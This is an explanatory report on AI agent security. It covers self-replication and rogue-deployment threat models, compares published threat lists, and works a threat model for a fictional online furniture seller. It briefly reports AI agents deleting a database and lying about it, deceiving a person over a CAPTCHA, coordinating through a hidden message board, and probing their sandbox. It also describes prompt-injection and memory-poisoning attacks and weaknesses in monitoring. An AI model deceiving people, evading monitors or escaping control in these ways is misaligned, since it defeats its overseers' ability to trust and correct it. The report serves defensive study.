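When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it judged rogue replication very unlikely within the next six months. It estimated that even on an aggressive projection, OpenAI's models would by April 2026 have only a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. METR expected replication to require much more reliability than that, because the agents would be evading police and fraud investigators. It also noted that agents that did well on programming tests still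 made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

### Objections about cost and size

One objection is that computing power is expensive. Air and colleagues estimate that renting a machine for the small Qwen models costs $1 to $2 an hour. At $1.50, one copy would cost $36 a day and a thousand copies about $13 million a year. An agent would have to earn that money without attracting attention or break into machines, and it could only use those with suitable processors.

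Size also makes a model harder to spread. The weights of the most capable models are secret, so they would have to be stolen first, and they may be too large for a single server. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes, which is more than most computers can run.

Smaller models have weakened both objections since 2024. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 12 October 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic with cheap household electronics, such as off-brand Android TV boxes. A 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps of self-replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed a simplified version of the process from start to finish.

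Zhou and Freeman calculate that if small models keep improving at the historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and small replicators may be possible soon after. This is an extrapolation from simplified tests. Even so, a threat model that treats the need for a data centre as a permanent barrier is out of date.

### Objections about detection and shutdown

Replication is conspicuous. Air and colleagues list large file transfers and unusual processor use among the signs a defender could look for. But they also point out that such activity is routine in organisations that work with AI models, which have the most suitable hardware. An accounting firm should notice a new AI model on its servers much more easily than a research laboratory would.

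Each copy in their experiments took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while organisations took a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to the security company Mandiant's 2024 report. The comparison is worrying but incomplete, because the median covers intrusions of all kinds. At that speed, the copies would also soon run out of targets. If their number doubled every hour, there would be about a thousand after ten hours and a million after twenty, probably far more than the number of vulnerable machines with the right processors.

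Cloud providers can close accounts and switch off rented machines, but first they have to learn what is running and be satisfied that they are allowed to act. A chain can also involve several companies. The four computers in the demonstration came from three providers in four countries. Household devices have no cloud provider that can switch them off, and Zhou and Freeman conclude that a replicator running on them would be hard to shut down because it has no central point. They also expect it to spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling over days rather than hours, which gives defenders more time. Defenders can shrink the population without finding every copy at once if they remove copies faster than new ones appear.

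### Is replication the right thing to worry about?

A deeper objection is that even if agents can replicate, it probably wouldn't matter much. Escaped agents would spend much of their effort hiding, and would fall behind the leading developers' models because they have far less computing power. Meanwhile, companies deliberately give millions of other agents access to sensitive systems. On this view, replication matters more as a measure of general ability than as a danger in itself.

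Developers have also given autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from its safeguard thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release. Models' measured ability to replicate rose over the same period, so these changes cannot reflect evidence that models had become worse at it.

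METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* considers "rogue deployments" inside AI companies, meaning groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. Such agents would not need to steal weights or rent computers, because the company already has both. METR concluded that agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The companies could redact information and withdraw without public notice, but they had no right to approve the final report.

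For organisations that do not develop AI, deliberate release by a person is the more immediate concern. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) describes a research prototype that learns as it spreads. Its makers say it could help the world prepare. *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (Page, 2026) appears to cover the same worm and reports that not all experts are alarmed. *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) considers the threat less novel than it seems.

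That view is reasonable, since worms have spread without AI for decades. But an ordinary worm exploits the flaws its author chose, so fixing those flaws stops it. An AI worm may look for a different flaw on each machine, as Qwen3.6-27B did in its chain. Defenders should still fix known flaws, but they also need to limit which machines can connect to each other, because that restricts a worm whatever flaw it finds.

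## How do published threat lists classify these dangers, and how reliable are they?

Security organisations and researchers publish lists of threats to AI agents, which defenders can work through so that they do not have to think of every danger themselves. The lists overlap a good deal but classify the threats differently, and there is little evidence about how many real threats a team would find by using them.

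### What each list counts

The security non-profit OWASP maintains two of the lists. Its agentic threats guide defines 17 threats (T1 to T17). Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from December 2025, has broader headings (ASI01 to ASI10). Sotiropoulos, a co-leader of the project, explains these headings in *Agentic Security* (2026).

MITRE's ATLAS lists attackers' techniques and groups them by purpose, such as gaining access or stealing data. MAESTRO, from an industry body called the Cloud Security Alliance, divides an agent system into seven layers, including the model, its data, the infrastructure and the wider "ecosystem" of agents. An analyst looks for threats in each layer. *Securing Agentic AI* (Narajala and Narayan, 2025) introduced ATFAA, which sorts nine threats into five domains: the agent's reasoning, its memory, its actions, its trust relationships and the oversight it receives.

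The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by government agencies from five countries, sorts risks by source into five classes: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure (the connections between agents, tools and the outside world) and accountability.

Suppose a supplier's invoice contains a hidden sentence. The expense agent reads it and stores a false rule that this supplier's bills need no checking. A week later, the agent pays a fake bill. Each list files this event differently:

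| List | Unit | Where the event belongs |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's threats guide | Threat | Goal manipulation (T6), memory poisoning (T1) and tool misuse (T2) |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Broad risk | Goal hijack (ASI01), memory and context poisoning (ASI06) and tool misuse (ASI02) |
| ATLAS | Attacker's technique | Prompt injection, then poisoning of the agent's memory |
| MAESTRO | Layer of the system | The data layer, which holds the false rule, and the agent software that acts on it |
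| ATFAA | Threat to one aspect of the agent | Memory poisoning (T3) and unauthorised action (T4) |
| Joint guidance | Source of the risk | Behaviour, because an outsider manipulated the agent, and privilege, because it could pay unchecked |

Classifying threats by layer helps a company divide the work between the teams that run each part of the system. Classifying them by technique helps people who write rules for detecting attacks, and the agencies' classes help a manager decide who is responsible for a risk.

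The lists are hard to combine, however. "T1" is memory poisoning in OWASP's guide but the hijacking of an agent's reasoning in ATFAA, so a code is ambiguous without the name of its list. One incident can also fall under several categories, so adding up the category counts would overstate the total.

### A category can suggest the wrong remedy

Sotiropoulos uses the Replit deletion of July 2025 as his example of a rogue agent (ASI10), a category for compromised or malicious agents that depart from their intended goals. He cites Replit's chief executive as saying that the agent hid the deletion and lied about it. A defender who accepted this label would probably start by monitoring agents for signs of bad intent.

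Wang and colleagues traced the loss to a database that development work shared with the live site. In the agencies' terms, this makes the deletion largely a design and configuration risk, and the evidence points to separate databases as a simpler remedy.

The agencies' own classes also overlap. Their example of a behaviour risk is an agent that installs software updates and can write to almost any file. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs, although the insider is not in the group allowed to order this. The agent behaved badly, but it could do so only because it had excessive access and nobody had made it check who was asking. A team should therefore establish the cause of an event before choosing a category, and it may need to record more than one.

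### What the lists cover

The table below shows how fully the lists treat the four capabilities: observing, changing things directly, acting through others and persisting. It splits persistence into the agent's memory and what the agent leaves elsewhere, such as scheduled jobs or copies of itself, because the lists treat memory much more fully. "Covered" means at least one entry is mainly about the capability. "Thin" means the capability appears only as an example, a consequence or a detail of something else.

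| List | Observing | Changing directly | Acting through others | Persisting in memory | Persisting elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's threats guide | Thin | Covered | Covered | Covered | Thin |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Thin | Covered | Covered | Covered | Thin |
| ATLAS | Covered | Covered | Thin | Covered | Thin |
| MAESTRO | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Thin |
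| ATFAA | Thin | Covered | Covered | Covered | Missing |
| Joint guidance | Covered | Covered | Covered | Thin | Thin |

These ratings are judgements. Those for ATLAS and MAESTRO are the least certain, because ATLAS grows as new attacks become known and MAESTRO's results depend heavily on the analyst.

OWASP's two agent lists cover observation only briefly because they treat a leak as the result of some other failure. Sotiropoulos, for instance, classifies the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's Copilot as goal hijack. Neither list has an entry for an agent that can read too much. This omission is partly deliberate, since OWASP has a separate list for applications built on language models that includes sensitive information disclosure, and it tells readers of the agent guide to use its other lists as well. An operator who uses only the agent guide will miss that material.

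The agencies come closer to treating observation as a danger in itself. They note that an agent system gathers users' prompts, company data and access keys in one place, which makes it an attractive target. They also describe a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings rather than only those of the person asking.

ATFAA has a domain called "temporal persistence", but the only threat in it concerns false information in the agent's memory or knowledge base. The domain does not cover an agent that leaves a scheduled job running. The Top 10 covers slightly more, because its definition of rogue agents includes those that "self-replicate", but that is one word in one entry. A defender who relied on any of these lists could easily check an agent's memory but overlook the jobs and credentials the agent had left behind.

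### Most entries assume an attacker

Only two of the 17 threats in OWASP's guide have short definitions that clearly apply even when there is no attacker: misaligned and deceptive behaviour (T7), and actions that nobody can trace because of poor logging (T8). Narajala and Narayan describe all nine ATFAA threats as forms of manipulation or attack.

This emphasis does not match the record of harm, since many damaging incidents involved no attacker. For example, no attacker was steering the agent that deleted PocketOS's live database, and the agent had no deceptive strategy that would place it clearly under T7.

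The joint guidance covers such cases better. Its behaviour class includes agents that misunderstand an instruction or find a harmful shortcut. For example, an agent whose goal is to keep a system running without restarts might disable security updates. An attack-based list used for an agent with access to valuable data should also include the agent's own mistakes.

### A place on a list is weak evidence

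The examples in a threat list can range from documented events to speculation. To illustrate misaligned behaviour, OWASP describes a model that persuaded a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it by pretending to have impaired vision, which happened during a test of GPT-4. It also describes a military simulation in which a drone "reportedly" treated an order to abort as an obstacle to its mission, with lethal results. The US Air Force officer who told that story said in 2023 that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment.

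Narajala and Narayan report that they drew their list from published research, theoretical analysis and past incidents, and that seven security and AI specialists reviewed it. They acknowledge that they did not test it extensively against working agents.

The threat ratings look more precise than they are. Each threat has a rating for likelihood, impact and difficulty of detection. The likelihood scale has three levels, up to "high", but the manipulation of people's trust in an agent has a likelihood of "very high". The difficulty of detecting hijacked reasoning is "severe", a word from the impact scale. These may only be slips, but they show that the ratings are informal opinions rather than measurements.

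OWASP consulted far more people. Sotiropoulos mentions hundreds of contributors, an expert review board and public consultation with bodies including NIST and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Broad consultation makes a list less likely to omit a threat that specialists already know about, but it cannot show how often a listed threat occurs or whether the recommended safeguard works.

### Which threats have researchers tested?

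In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (September 2026), Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues reviewed research to separate threats that had been tested from those that had only been named. They searched six databases and repositories for work published between 2022 and 2026, and followed references from relevant surveys and studies. They included research on attacks against agents, weaknesses in parts such as memory, risks from an agent's interactions, and ways of classifying agent-specific threats. They excluded attacks on ordinary language models unless the attack exploited or affected something specific to agents. They derived 32 families of threat from the resulting 66 studies.

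They describe each family with four sets of labels. For the poisoned invoice, these might be:

- the part affected, such as the agent's memory
- the boundary that the attack crosses, in this case between the agent and its environment
- the security property that fails, such as the integrity of what the agent knows
- the kinds of agent system on which researchers have tried the attack.

A family can have several labels of each kind, so a defender can use both "memory poisoning" and "unauthorised payment". The labels do not record the order of events, so an investigator would still need a timeline to see that the false rule came before the payment.

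To judge the evidence, Baek and colleagues selected 22 studies that carried out at least one attack, described it in enough detail and released some material, such as code or test data. They also examined 11 benchmarks, but ten of these are associated with studies among the 22, so the two sets do not provide independent evidence.

### How mature is the testing?

Baek and colleagues assess maturity by comparing what kinds of system researchers tested, how realistic the setting was, how the researchers defined success, whether they tested defences and what others would need to repeat the work. They deliberately avoid a single score.

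The definition of success is particularly important because two studies can report the same success rate for very different events. Baek and colleagues recommend separating three levels. For example, a planted sentence might tell the expense agent to pay a stranger. The attack compromises the model when the model's response changes, compromises the agent when the agent selects the payment tool, and affects the system only when the money leaves the account.

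Existing tests mix these levels. In one of the 22 studies, the attacker intercepted messages between agents and succeeded if the agents gave altered answers to a multiple-choice test. Another study counted fictitious personal details that one agent extracted from another. A defender cannot compare the two studies' percentages, and neither measures how often an agent would make a harmful payment.

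The evidence is also uneven:

- Sixteen of the 22 studies tested single agents and six tested groups.
- Ten of the 11 benchmarks concern single agents.
- Seven of the 22 studies tested a defence, though this count does not show how good the tests were.
- Most of the work concerns prompt injection, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, poisoned memory and attacks through tools.

Human oversight, weaknesses in governance and attacks that persist across sessions receive much less attention. The review's summary of what the 22 studies demonstrated includes no attack that deceives or overwhelms a human approver. OWASP lists both dangers (T15 and T10), and ATFAA gives manipulation of people's trust its highest likelihood rating. Experts therefore consider these threats important, but the selected studies offer little evidence on how often they succeed.

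Results for one group of agents may not apply to another. The study of intercepted messages found that agents that pass work along a chain are particularly vulnerable, while the study of leaked personal details found that chains usually leaked less than most other arrangements. The studies gave the attacker different powers and measured different harms, so their results do not contradict each other, and neither shows whether chains are generally safe.

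### What the review leaves out

Baek and colleagues stress that gaps in their 22 studies do not show gaps in research as a whole, because they excluded studies that released no material. Some relevant evidence comes from outside such studies. Anthropic's August 2026 experiment with planted dangerous commands measured how well people supervise an agent, but not whether an attacker could deliberately wear them down. In the UK AI Security Institute's July test, an agent tried to deceive real software developers.

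The review includes misaligned behaviour only if an attacker caused it, somebody planted it or it could be exploited as a security failure, so it is of little use for understanding ordinary mistakes. A defender should use it to judge the evidence on attacks, and use incident records and replications for accidents.

### How many threats do people find?

Even a complete threat list is useful only if people can apply it. Researchers have tested how well people apply the STRIDE checklist by giving teams a system description and comparing the threats they reported with an expert answer key.

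In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen observed 57 master's students over three years. In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams analysed a newspaper publisher's digital system. The average team spent 25 hours, correctly identified 21.1 threats, reported 4.9 incorrect ones and missed 38.7.

On average, 81 per cent of the threats a team reported were correct, but a team found only 36 per cent of the threats it should have found. In the third year, 16 students analysed a version of the system that already had some security controls. Their teams did slightly worse, at 76 and 31 per cent, although they spent almost three times as long.

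Results varied widely around these averages. The best team found 53 threats and missed two, while the weakest found eight and missed 52. In the first two years, teams that spent more time did not reliably find more threats. The students seemed unaware of how much they had missed, so a team's confidence in its threat model is weak evidence that the model is complete.

Scandariato and colleagues counted a threat as missed only if it appeared in STRIDE's published catalogue and applied to the system but was absent from the team's report. The 36 per cent therefore measures how well students applied a known list, and they may have found a smaller share of all real dangers.

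### Why the error rates differ

Mbaka and Tuma repeated a different experiment in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022). They randomly assigned 45 students, in 22 teams, to check either each element of a home-monitoring system or each interaction between elements. The original experiment had 110 students, who worked in larger teams and had about twice as much time.

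The much smaller industrial study *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) compares one team that used ordinary STRIDE with another that used a variant focused on the most serious risks.

| Study and method | Correct threats per team | Wrong threats per team | Average share of reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, first two years | 21.1 | 4.9 | 81% |
| Original experiment, by element | 14.3 | 14.2 | 62% |
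| Original experiment, by interaction | 11.6 | 15 | 58% |
| Mbaka and Tuma, by element | 5.3 | 11.3 | 40% |
| Mbaka and Tuma, by interaction | 5.9 | 9.5 | 43% |
| *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, ordinary STRIDE | 12 | 0 | 100% |
| *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, risk-first variant | 13 | 0 | 100% |

Professionals appear far more accurate than students, but part of the difference comes from the marking. Mbaka and Tuma counted a threat as wrong if the team didn't describe it properly. One team reported 63 wrong threats, and without that team, the average number of wrong threats among teams that worked by element would fall from 11.3 to about 6.5. In the industrial study, the team using ordinary STRIDE documented 27 threats, but the researchers set aside 15 that lacked enough information. If those 15 had counted as wrong, 44 per cent of the team's threats would have been correct,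 close to the students' result.

Mbaka and Tuma found no significant difference between the two ways of applying STRIDE, but could not show that the two were equivalent. They did not count missed threats. The evidence for other methods is similarly inconclusive. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat* (2024) cites an experiment in which people found more threats with attack trees than with misuse cases (short accounts of how someone might abuse a system), but the difference was not statistically significant.

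Most of the participants in these studies were students, so the results do not establish an error rate for experienced security teams. They still give a defender good reason to have more than one group look for threats. If each group independently found 36 per cent of the threats, two groups would find 59 per cent and three would find 74 per cent. Real groups would find fewer, because they tend to overlook the same threats. In the newspaper study, for example, teams missed almost three times as many denial-of-service threats as they found.

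### Is there a comparable test for agents?

None of these experiments asked people to analyse an AI agent, and it is unclear whether any experiment has. OWASP's guide, ATFAA and the joint guidance give no figures for how many threats their users find, miss or wrongly report. Baek and colleagues reviewed attacks on agents and ways of classifying them, but did not measure how well people anticipate those attacks.

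The STRIDE results probably do not transfer directly to AI agents. An agent's behaviour is harder to predict from a diagram, but an analyst can start from its tools and permissions instead. It would take a test to determine which effect is larger.

Longer lists might not help. Scandariato and colleagues calculated that applying STRIDE to every element of the newspaper system would have produced an average of 214 threats, from diagrams that averaged about 14 elements. The students avoided this by analysing similar elements together. A team that applied 17 agent threats to each of 30 tools would have 510 combinations. It could easily spend its time documenting them and give too little thought to a tool that can delete the company's data.

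### The case for new categories

Some researchers think that agents need their own threat categories, because an attack on an agent can pass all the usual security checks. A login system checks who is making a request, and an access rule checks whether that person or program may make it, but neither checks whether an agent has misunderstood its task.

Piccardo, Italiano and Martino develop this argument in *The Agentic Kill Chain*. Their example is A2A, a protocol that agents use to send one another tasks. A2A can confirm which agent sent a request, but not whether the request makes sense for an agent in that role. If an attacker misleads the expense agent, that agent can use genuine credentials to ask a payment agent to send money, and the payment agent receives a permitted request from an agent it trusts.

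Piccardo and colleagues therefore follow an attack through what the agent perceives, how it reasons, which other agents it influences and what finally happens. They illustrate this with a fraud scenario of their own, which makes the gap easy to understand but does not show how often such an attack would succeed or whether the new framework would help analysts foresee it.

*Turning the OWASP Agentic Top 10 into Operational AI Security*, an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, similarly argues that the most damaging cases often involve actions the agent was technically allowed to take. Narajala and Narayan add attacks that take effect long after someone plants them. They think existing frameworks too often treat an agent as an ordinary application that contains a language model.

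### The case for existing categories

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want organisations to manage AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks. Agents run on software and hardware, communicate over networks and face many of the same threats as other IT systems. A company that treats agent security as a separate discipline may apply its usual controls inconsistently. Hale takes a similar position in *Agentic security doesn't need a whole new definition* (2026).

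ATFAA unexpectedly supports this view, because Narajala and Narayan assign each of their nine threats to at least one STRIDE category. For example, they classify corrupted memory as tampering and an unauthorised action as elevation of privilege. Hardy's confused deputy shows that the misuse of permitted actions is not new either.

Existing controls would also have prevented much of the damage in known accidents. At PocketOS, for example, a security team could have objected to the token's excessive permissions by strictly applying least privilege, without needing a new threat category.

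Some threats fit STRIDE poorly, though. Narajala and Narayan classify the manipulation of people's trust as spoofing, but an agent can mislead a manager without pretending to be anyone else. Even if a team can put a threat in a category once someone has described it, the category may not help them think of it in the first place.

### How much separates the two sides?

In practice, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The agencies want to keep established frameworks as the main guide, but they also recommend modelling threats with up-to-date lists for agents, naming OWASP and ATLAS. They concede that governance designed for people does not always work for agents. Supporters of new categories still recommend familiar controls such as restricted permissions, separation between systems and reliable logs.

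A list made for agents is most useful if it leads people to find important threats that they would miss with STRIDE and a strict review of permissions, but no experiment described here tests whether it does. The message board at OpenAI is a case where such a list might have helped. STRIDE has categories for the harm that followed, but a team whose diagram showed no connection between the agents would have had little reason to apply those categories to communication between them. The Top 10's warning that agents may "collude" could have prompted someone to ask whether the agents could exchange messages.

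On the present evidence, existing categories are the better basis for choosing controls, because organisations already have people and procedures for applying them. Agent lists are more useful as prompts when looking for threats. Neither adequately covers damage an agent does when nobody is attacking it, so a team should also check what damage the agent could do by mistake with each of its permissions.

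## How does a defender turn these categories into a working threat model?

Checking what damage each permission could do is easier with a specific agent as an example. Suppose a company with 30 staff sells garden furniture online and runs one agent that answers customers' emails, corrects the website's code and pays suppliers' small invoices. One agent does all three jobs because they overlap. For example, when a customer reports that a bench's listed width is wrong, the agent can fix the page and apologise in the same session. The company and all figures about it are invented.

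### Listing what the agent can reach

Saul (2026), who manages the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers through security incidents, recommends that before anything goes wrong, an organisation should catalogue the logins and keys its AI system uses, trace the system's data flows from end to end, describe how the system can fail, and work out what the organisation could isolate without halting the business. According to Johnson's account of the US agencies' October 2026 guidance, security teams should examine the harness, the host and the network as well as the model.

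The furniture company starts with the credentials and checks what each one can do, whatever its original purpose. It finds three surprises:

- The payment key allows single payments of up to £50,000, because somebody copied the finance manager's settings.
- The token for the website's code puts changes on the live site at once, with no review.
- An old file among the code contains the password to the customer database, which none of the agent's jobs requires.

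For each part of the system, the company then writes down where the trust boundary lies, which capabilities the agent has there, where harm could come from and how bad it could be.

| Part | Trust boundary | Capability | Sources of harm | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer mailbox | Strangers' text reaches the agent | Observation, and effects through the people who read its replies | An outsider's hidden instruction, or a reply to the wrong customer | Customers' names, addresses and orders leak |
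| Website code | An edit reaches the live site | Direct change, and persistence because the code keeps running | A hidden instruction, a mistake, or a shortcut past a failing test | The checkout page sends card details to a thief |
| Payment account | An invoice becomes a bank transfer | Direct change | A fake invoice, a duplicate payment, or an employee who misuses the agent | £50,000 goes to a thief in one payment |
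| Memory | Notes from one session reach the next | Persistence | False bank details that an outsider planted or the agent misread | Months of payments go to the wrong account |
| Host and stored keys | The agent's session meets the rest of the network | Observation, direct change and persistence | An agent that breaks its limits to finish a task | A working key or scheduled job survives after the company stops the agent |

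The most worrying route crosses several rows, because a stranger's email could lead the agent to edit the checkout page so that it collects every customer's card details. A team that studied one row at a time could miss this, so the company draws an arrow from each source of text to each thing the agent can change. The agent also has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, since it reads private data, reads strangers' text and can send email.

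Saul's advice on failure includes looking for places where a compromise could hide behind normal behaviour. In this company, the most likely place is a payment to a regular supplier whose bank details have changed. The name and amount would look right, so nobody would notice until the real supplier complained.

### Putting numbers on one route

The company can estimate the risk from one route at a time. Suppose one email a month contains a fake invoice and a hidden instruction to pay it, and each email has a 5 per cent chance of success. The chance that all 12 fail is 0.95^12, or about 54 per cent, so the chance of at least one success in a year is about 46 per cent. On average, 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 emails a year would succeed. If every success costs the full £50,000 that the key allows, the expected loss is 0.6 × £50,000 = £30,000 a year.

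The company is considering two improvements, a filter that halves the attacker's success rate and a payment limit of £500.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one success in a year | Expected successes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50,000 limit, no filter | 46% | 0.6 | £30,000 |
| £50,000 limit, with the filter | 26% | 0.3 | £15,000 |
| £500 limit, no filter | 46% | 0.6 | £300 |
| £500 limit, with the filter | 26% | 0.3 | £150 |

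The filter saves £15,000 and the lower limit saves £29,700. The success rate and the number of messages are guesses, but the comparison hardly depends on them. If the attacker's behaviour stays the same, the lower limit divides the loss by 100 whatever the success rate.

Some years would also be much worse than the £30,000 average. With the original limit and no filter, the company would lose nothing in 54 per cent of years, £50,000 in 34 per cent and at least £100,000 in 12 per cent. A business that could not survive losing £100,000 should plan for that 12 per cent and pay less attention to the average.

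### Where the sum breaks down

The calculation assumes that each message has the same, independent chance of success, but real attackers adapt. An attacker who receives one payment has good reason to write again the same day, and automation makes extra attempts easy. If hostile messages arrived daily instead of monthly, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.6 to about 18, and the expected loss under the £500 limit would rise from £300 to about £9,100. The chance of success per message can also rise, because attackers can learn from failures.

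A cap on total spending limits losses whatever the odds of an attack. If the payment provider refuses anything beyond £2,000 a month, the company cannot lose more than £24,000 a year by this route, even if every hostile message succeeds. That is far more than £300, but the company can rely on it as long as the agent cannot change the cap.

The sum also fails when agents behave alike. Suppose the company runs ten copies of its agent, each with a £50,000 limit, and one hostile message reaches them all. The expected loss is 10 × 0.05 × £50,000 = £25,000. If the copies react independently, the chance of losing more than £100,000 is about 1 per cent. If they all react in the same way, the expected loss is unchanged, but there is a 5 per cent chance of losing £500,000. The company should therefore cap the copies' combined spending.

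Copies that can exchange messages are even more dangerous, as OpenAI found in July. Its agents created their message board in the file-sharing system of Artifactory, a product that stores software packages, according to IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026).

Finally, the sum covers only one route. It omits the agent's own mistakes, such as paying an invoice twice, and harms that no spending limit can reduce, such as a leak of customers' addresses. The company can rank these risks by their worst outcome and by how hard they would be to reverse, without inventing a monetary value for each.

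### Matching safeguards to capabilities

The company now chooses safeguards for each capability, and records what each one cannot do.

| Capability | Safeguard | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent can look up only the orders of the customer who wrote, and can reply only to that customer | An attacker who controls a customer's mailbox still gets that customer's details |
| Direct change to code | Its token covers one website and can only propose changes, which a person publishes; earlier versions stay available | The reviewer may miss a fault, and an earlier version cannot recover stolen card details |
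| Direct change to money | Payments go only to listed suppliers, with caps of £500 each and £2,000 a month | False invoices can still use up the monthly cap, and a genuine urgent bill may have to wait |
| Effects through others | Staff see the original invoice beside the agent's summary | A tired employee may approve it without reading |
| Persistence | Keys expire at the end of each session and notes after 30 days; each note records its source | A false note can do harm for 30 days, and published code does not expire |
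| All four | Logs go to a separate system that the agent cannot alter, and staff can stop the agent | Logs help only if someone reads them, and stopping the agent does not undo its work |

The restriction on which orders the agent can look up protects the other customers. A rule that the agent may reply only to the sender doesn't protect them when the sender is the attacker, because the agent would then send their data to the attacker.

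The company gains most by splitting the agent into three. One reads mail and drafts replies, another proposes code changes, and a third prepares payments. The mail reader passes on only fixed fields, such as a supplier's number, an invoice number and an amount. Ordinary software checks these fields and takes the bank details from a list that no agent can edit. Fields that accept only numbers block hidden sentences, but a false amount can still get through. This arrangement is less convenient, because a customer's complaint about the bench must now go through a form before anyone corrects the page.

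All of these limits work outside the model. Jin and colleagues built their Agentao software on the same principle, so the model proposes an action and the program that hosts the agent decides whether to carry it out. They match eight threats to safeguards of this kind. For example, to prevent memory from revealing one customer's details during another's task, they suggest restricting which notes a session can load and removing sensitive details. Plugins can let an agent do more than a user expects, so they suggest registering and isolating each new capability. They offer no formal guarantee of safety and note that operators still need securely written tools.

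### Assuming that agents will find the mistakes

NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to assume, when designing controls, that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. The furniture company should therefore assume that the agent has read the forgotten database password, change it, and check what else the password opens. Before it used an agent, the company could have treated the password as a minor problem, because a person working on the website might never open the file containing it.

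There is evidence that agents notice such things. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that when it ran the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. It did so despite AISI's initial countermeasures. This was one agent on one platform, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show how much a sandbox can reveal through small traces left in it.

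Defenders can use the same ability. In July AISI published a case study in which it used leading models to look for misconfigurations on its own platform. The furniture company could ask a model to review its settings, preferably on a copy of the system. The US agencies recommend testing controls with both people and AI systems, but using AI systems only where an action outside the test's scope could not harm anything critical.

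A search for misconfigurations finds settings that differ from what the organisation intended, but it may miss bad decisions that were deliberate. In AISI's July incident, the agents reached real people through internet access that the institute had intentionally allowed. The company should therefore also ask someone outside the project to challenge its intended settings, starting with the combination of customer mail and live website code.

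### Checking the plan against the ten practices

The October guidance contains ten voluntary practices in five stages. They make a useful checklist because most cover what happens after prevention fails, which a team focused on permissions can easily neglect.

| Stage | Practices | What the furniture company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff | Narrow the keys, name the people who may stop the agent, and hold a drill |
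| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Testing and securing the monitors | Set alarms on payments and website changes, then trigger each one deliberately |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence; 6. Limiting and shutting down unwanted activity | Save the logs and revoke the agent's keys |
| Recover | 7. Checking and strengthening containment before agents resume | Close the route that the incident used before restarting |
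| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Sharing information publicly | Warn customers and suppliers, make any report the law requires, and publish what others could learn |

The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, but NSA (2026) strongly encourages all organisations that use these systems to adopt the practices too. A 30-person company will have to scale them down. For instance, it can't hire a specialist auditor for every change, but it can pay an outside contractor to try to defeat its controls once a year.

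Some of the more detailed advice costs little for an organisation of any size. The agencies recommend giving agents clear instructions about a task's scope and restrictions, routing any network access through a monitored gateway, and discarding infrastructure after one use where possible. A fresh host for each session would remove any scheduled job that the furniture company's agent had left on the old one, but not a job in a cloud service or a false note in a separate memory store.

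The agencies also want organisations to set severity criteria in advance. The company might call any payment to an unlisted account severe, even one of £5, because it means a control has failed. A blocked attempt would be a near-miss and worth investigating for the same reason.

Practices 5 and 6 can conflict because shutting down the host immediately may destroy evidence, but copying files first gives the agent more time. Sending the logs to a separate system as the agent works largely removes this conflict.

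### Logs and monitors the agent cannot influence

SANS, the security training organisation, asks in its readiness checklist whether a company could prove that nobody had tampered with its records, or could only report finding no evidence of tampering. To meet the higher standard, the furniture company could let the harness add entries to the log but let neither the harness nor the agent change or delete them. The company could also compare the log with the bank's own list of payments.

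Somebody or something has to watch the logs. Johnson reports in CyberScoop that Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that leading AI companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there was so much data. The October guidance cautions against relying on AI monitors alone. Security and AI experts interviewed by CyberScoop favour a combination of human oversight, technical controls and AI systems.

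Such caution is sensible because nobody knows precisely how well the monitors work. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood, and warns that some of the most useful could degrade as AI develops. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that AI developers tightened containment quickly after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace.

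The furniture company's agent is easier to monitor than a research laboratory's because its normal work is narrow. Simple rules can raise an alarm when the agent tries to pay an unlisted account, prepares more than five payments in an hour or edits the checkout page. An attacker cannot change the result of such a rule with persuasive text. The rules will miss harm that stays within normal limits, such as a plausible false invoice for £200, so a person should also compare a sample of payments with the goods that arrived.

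### Practising on a copy

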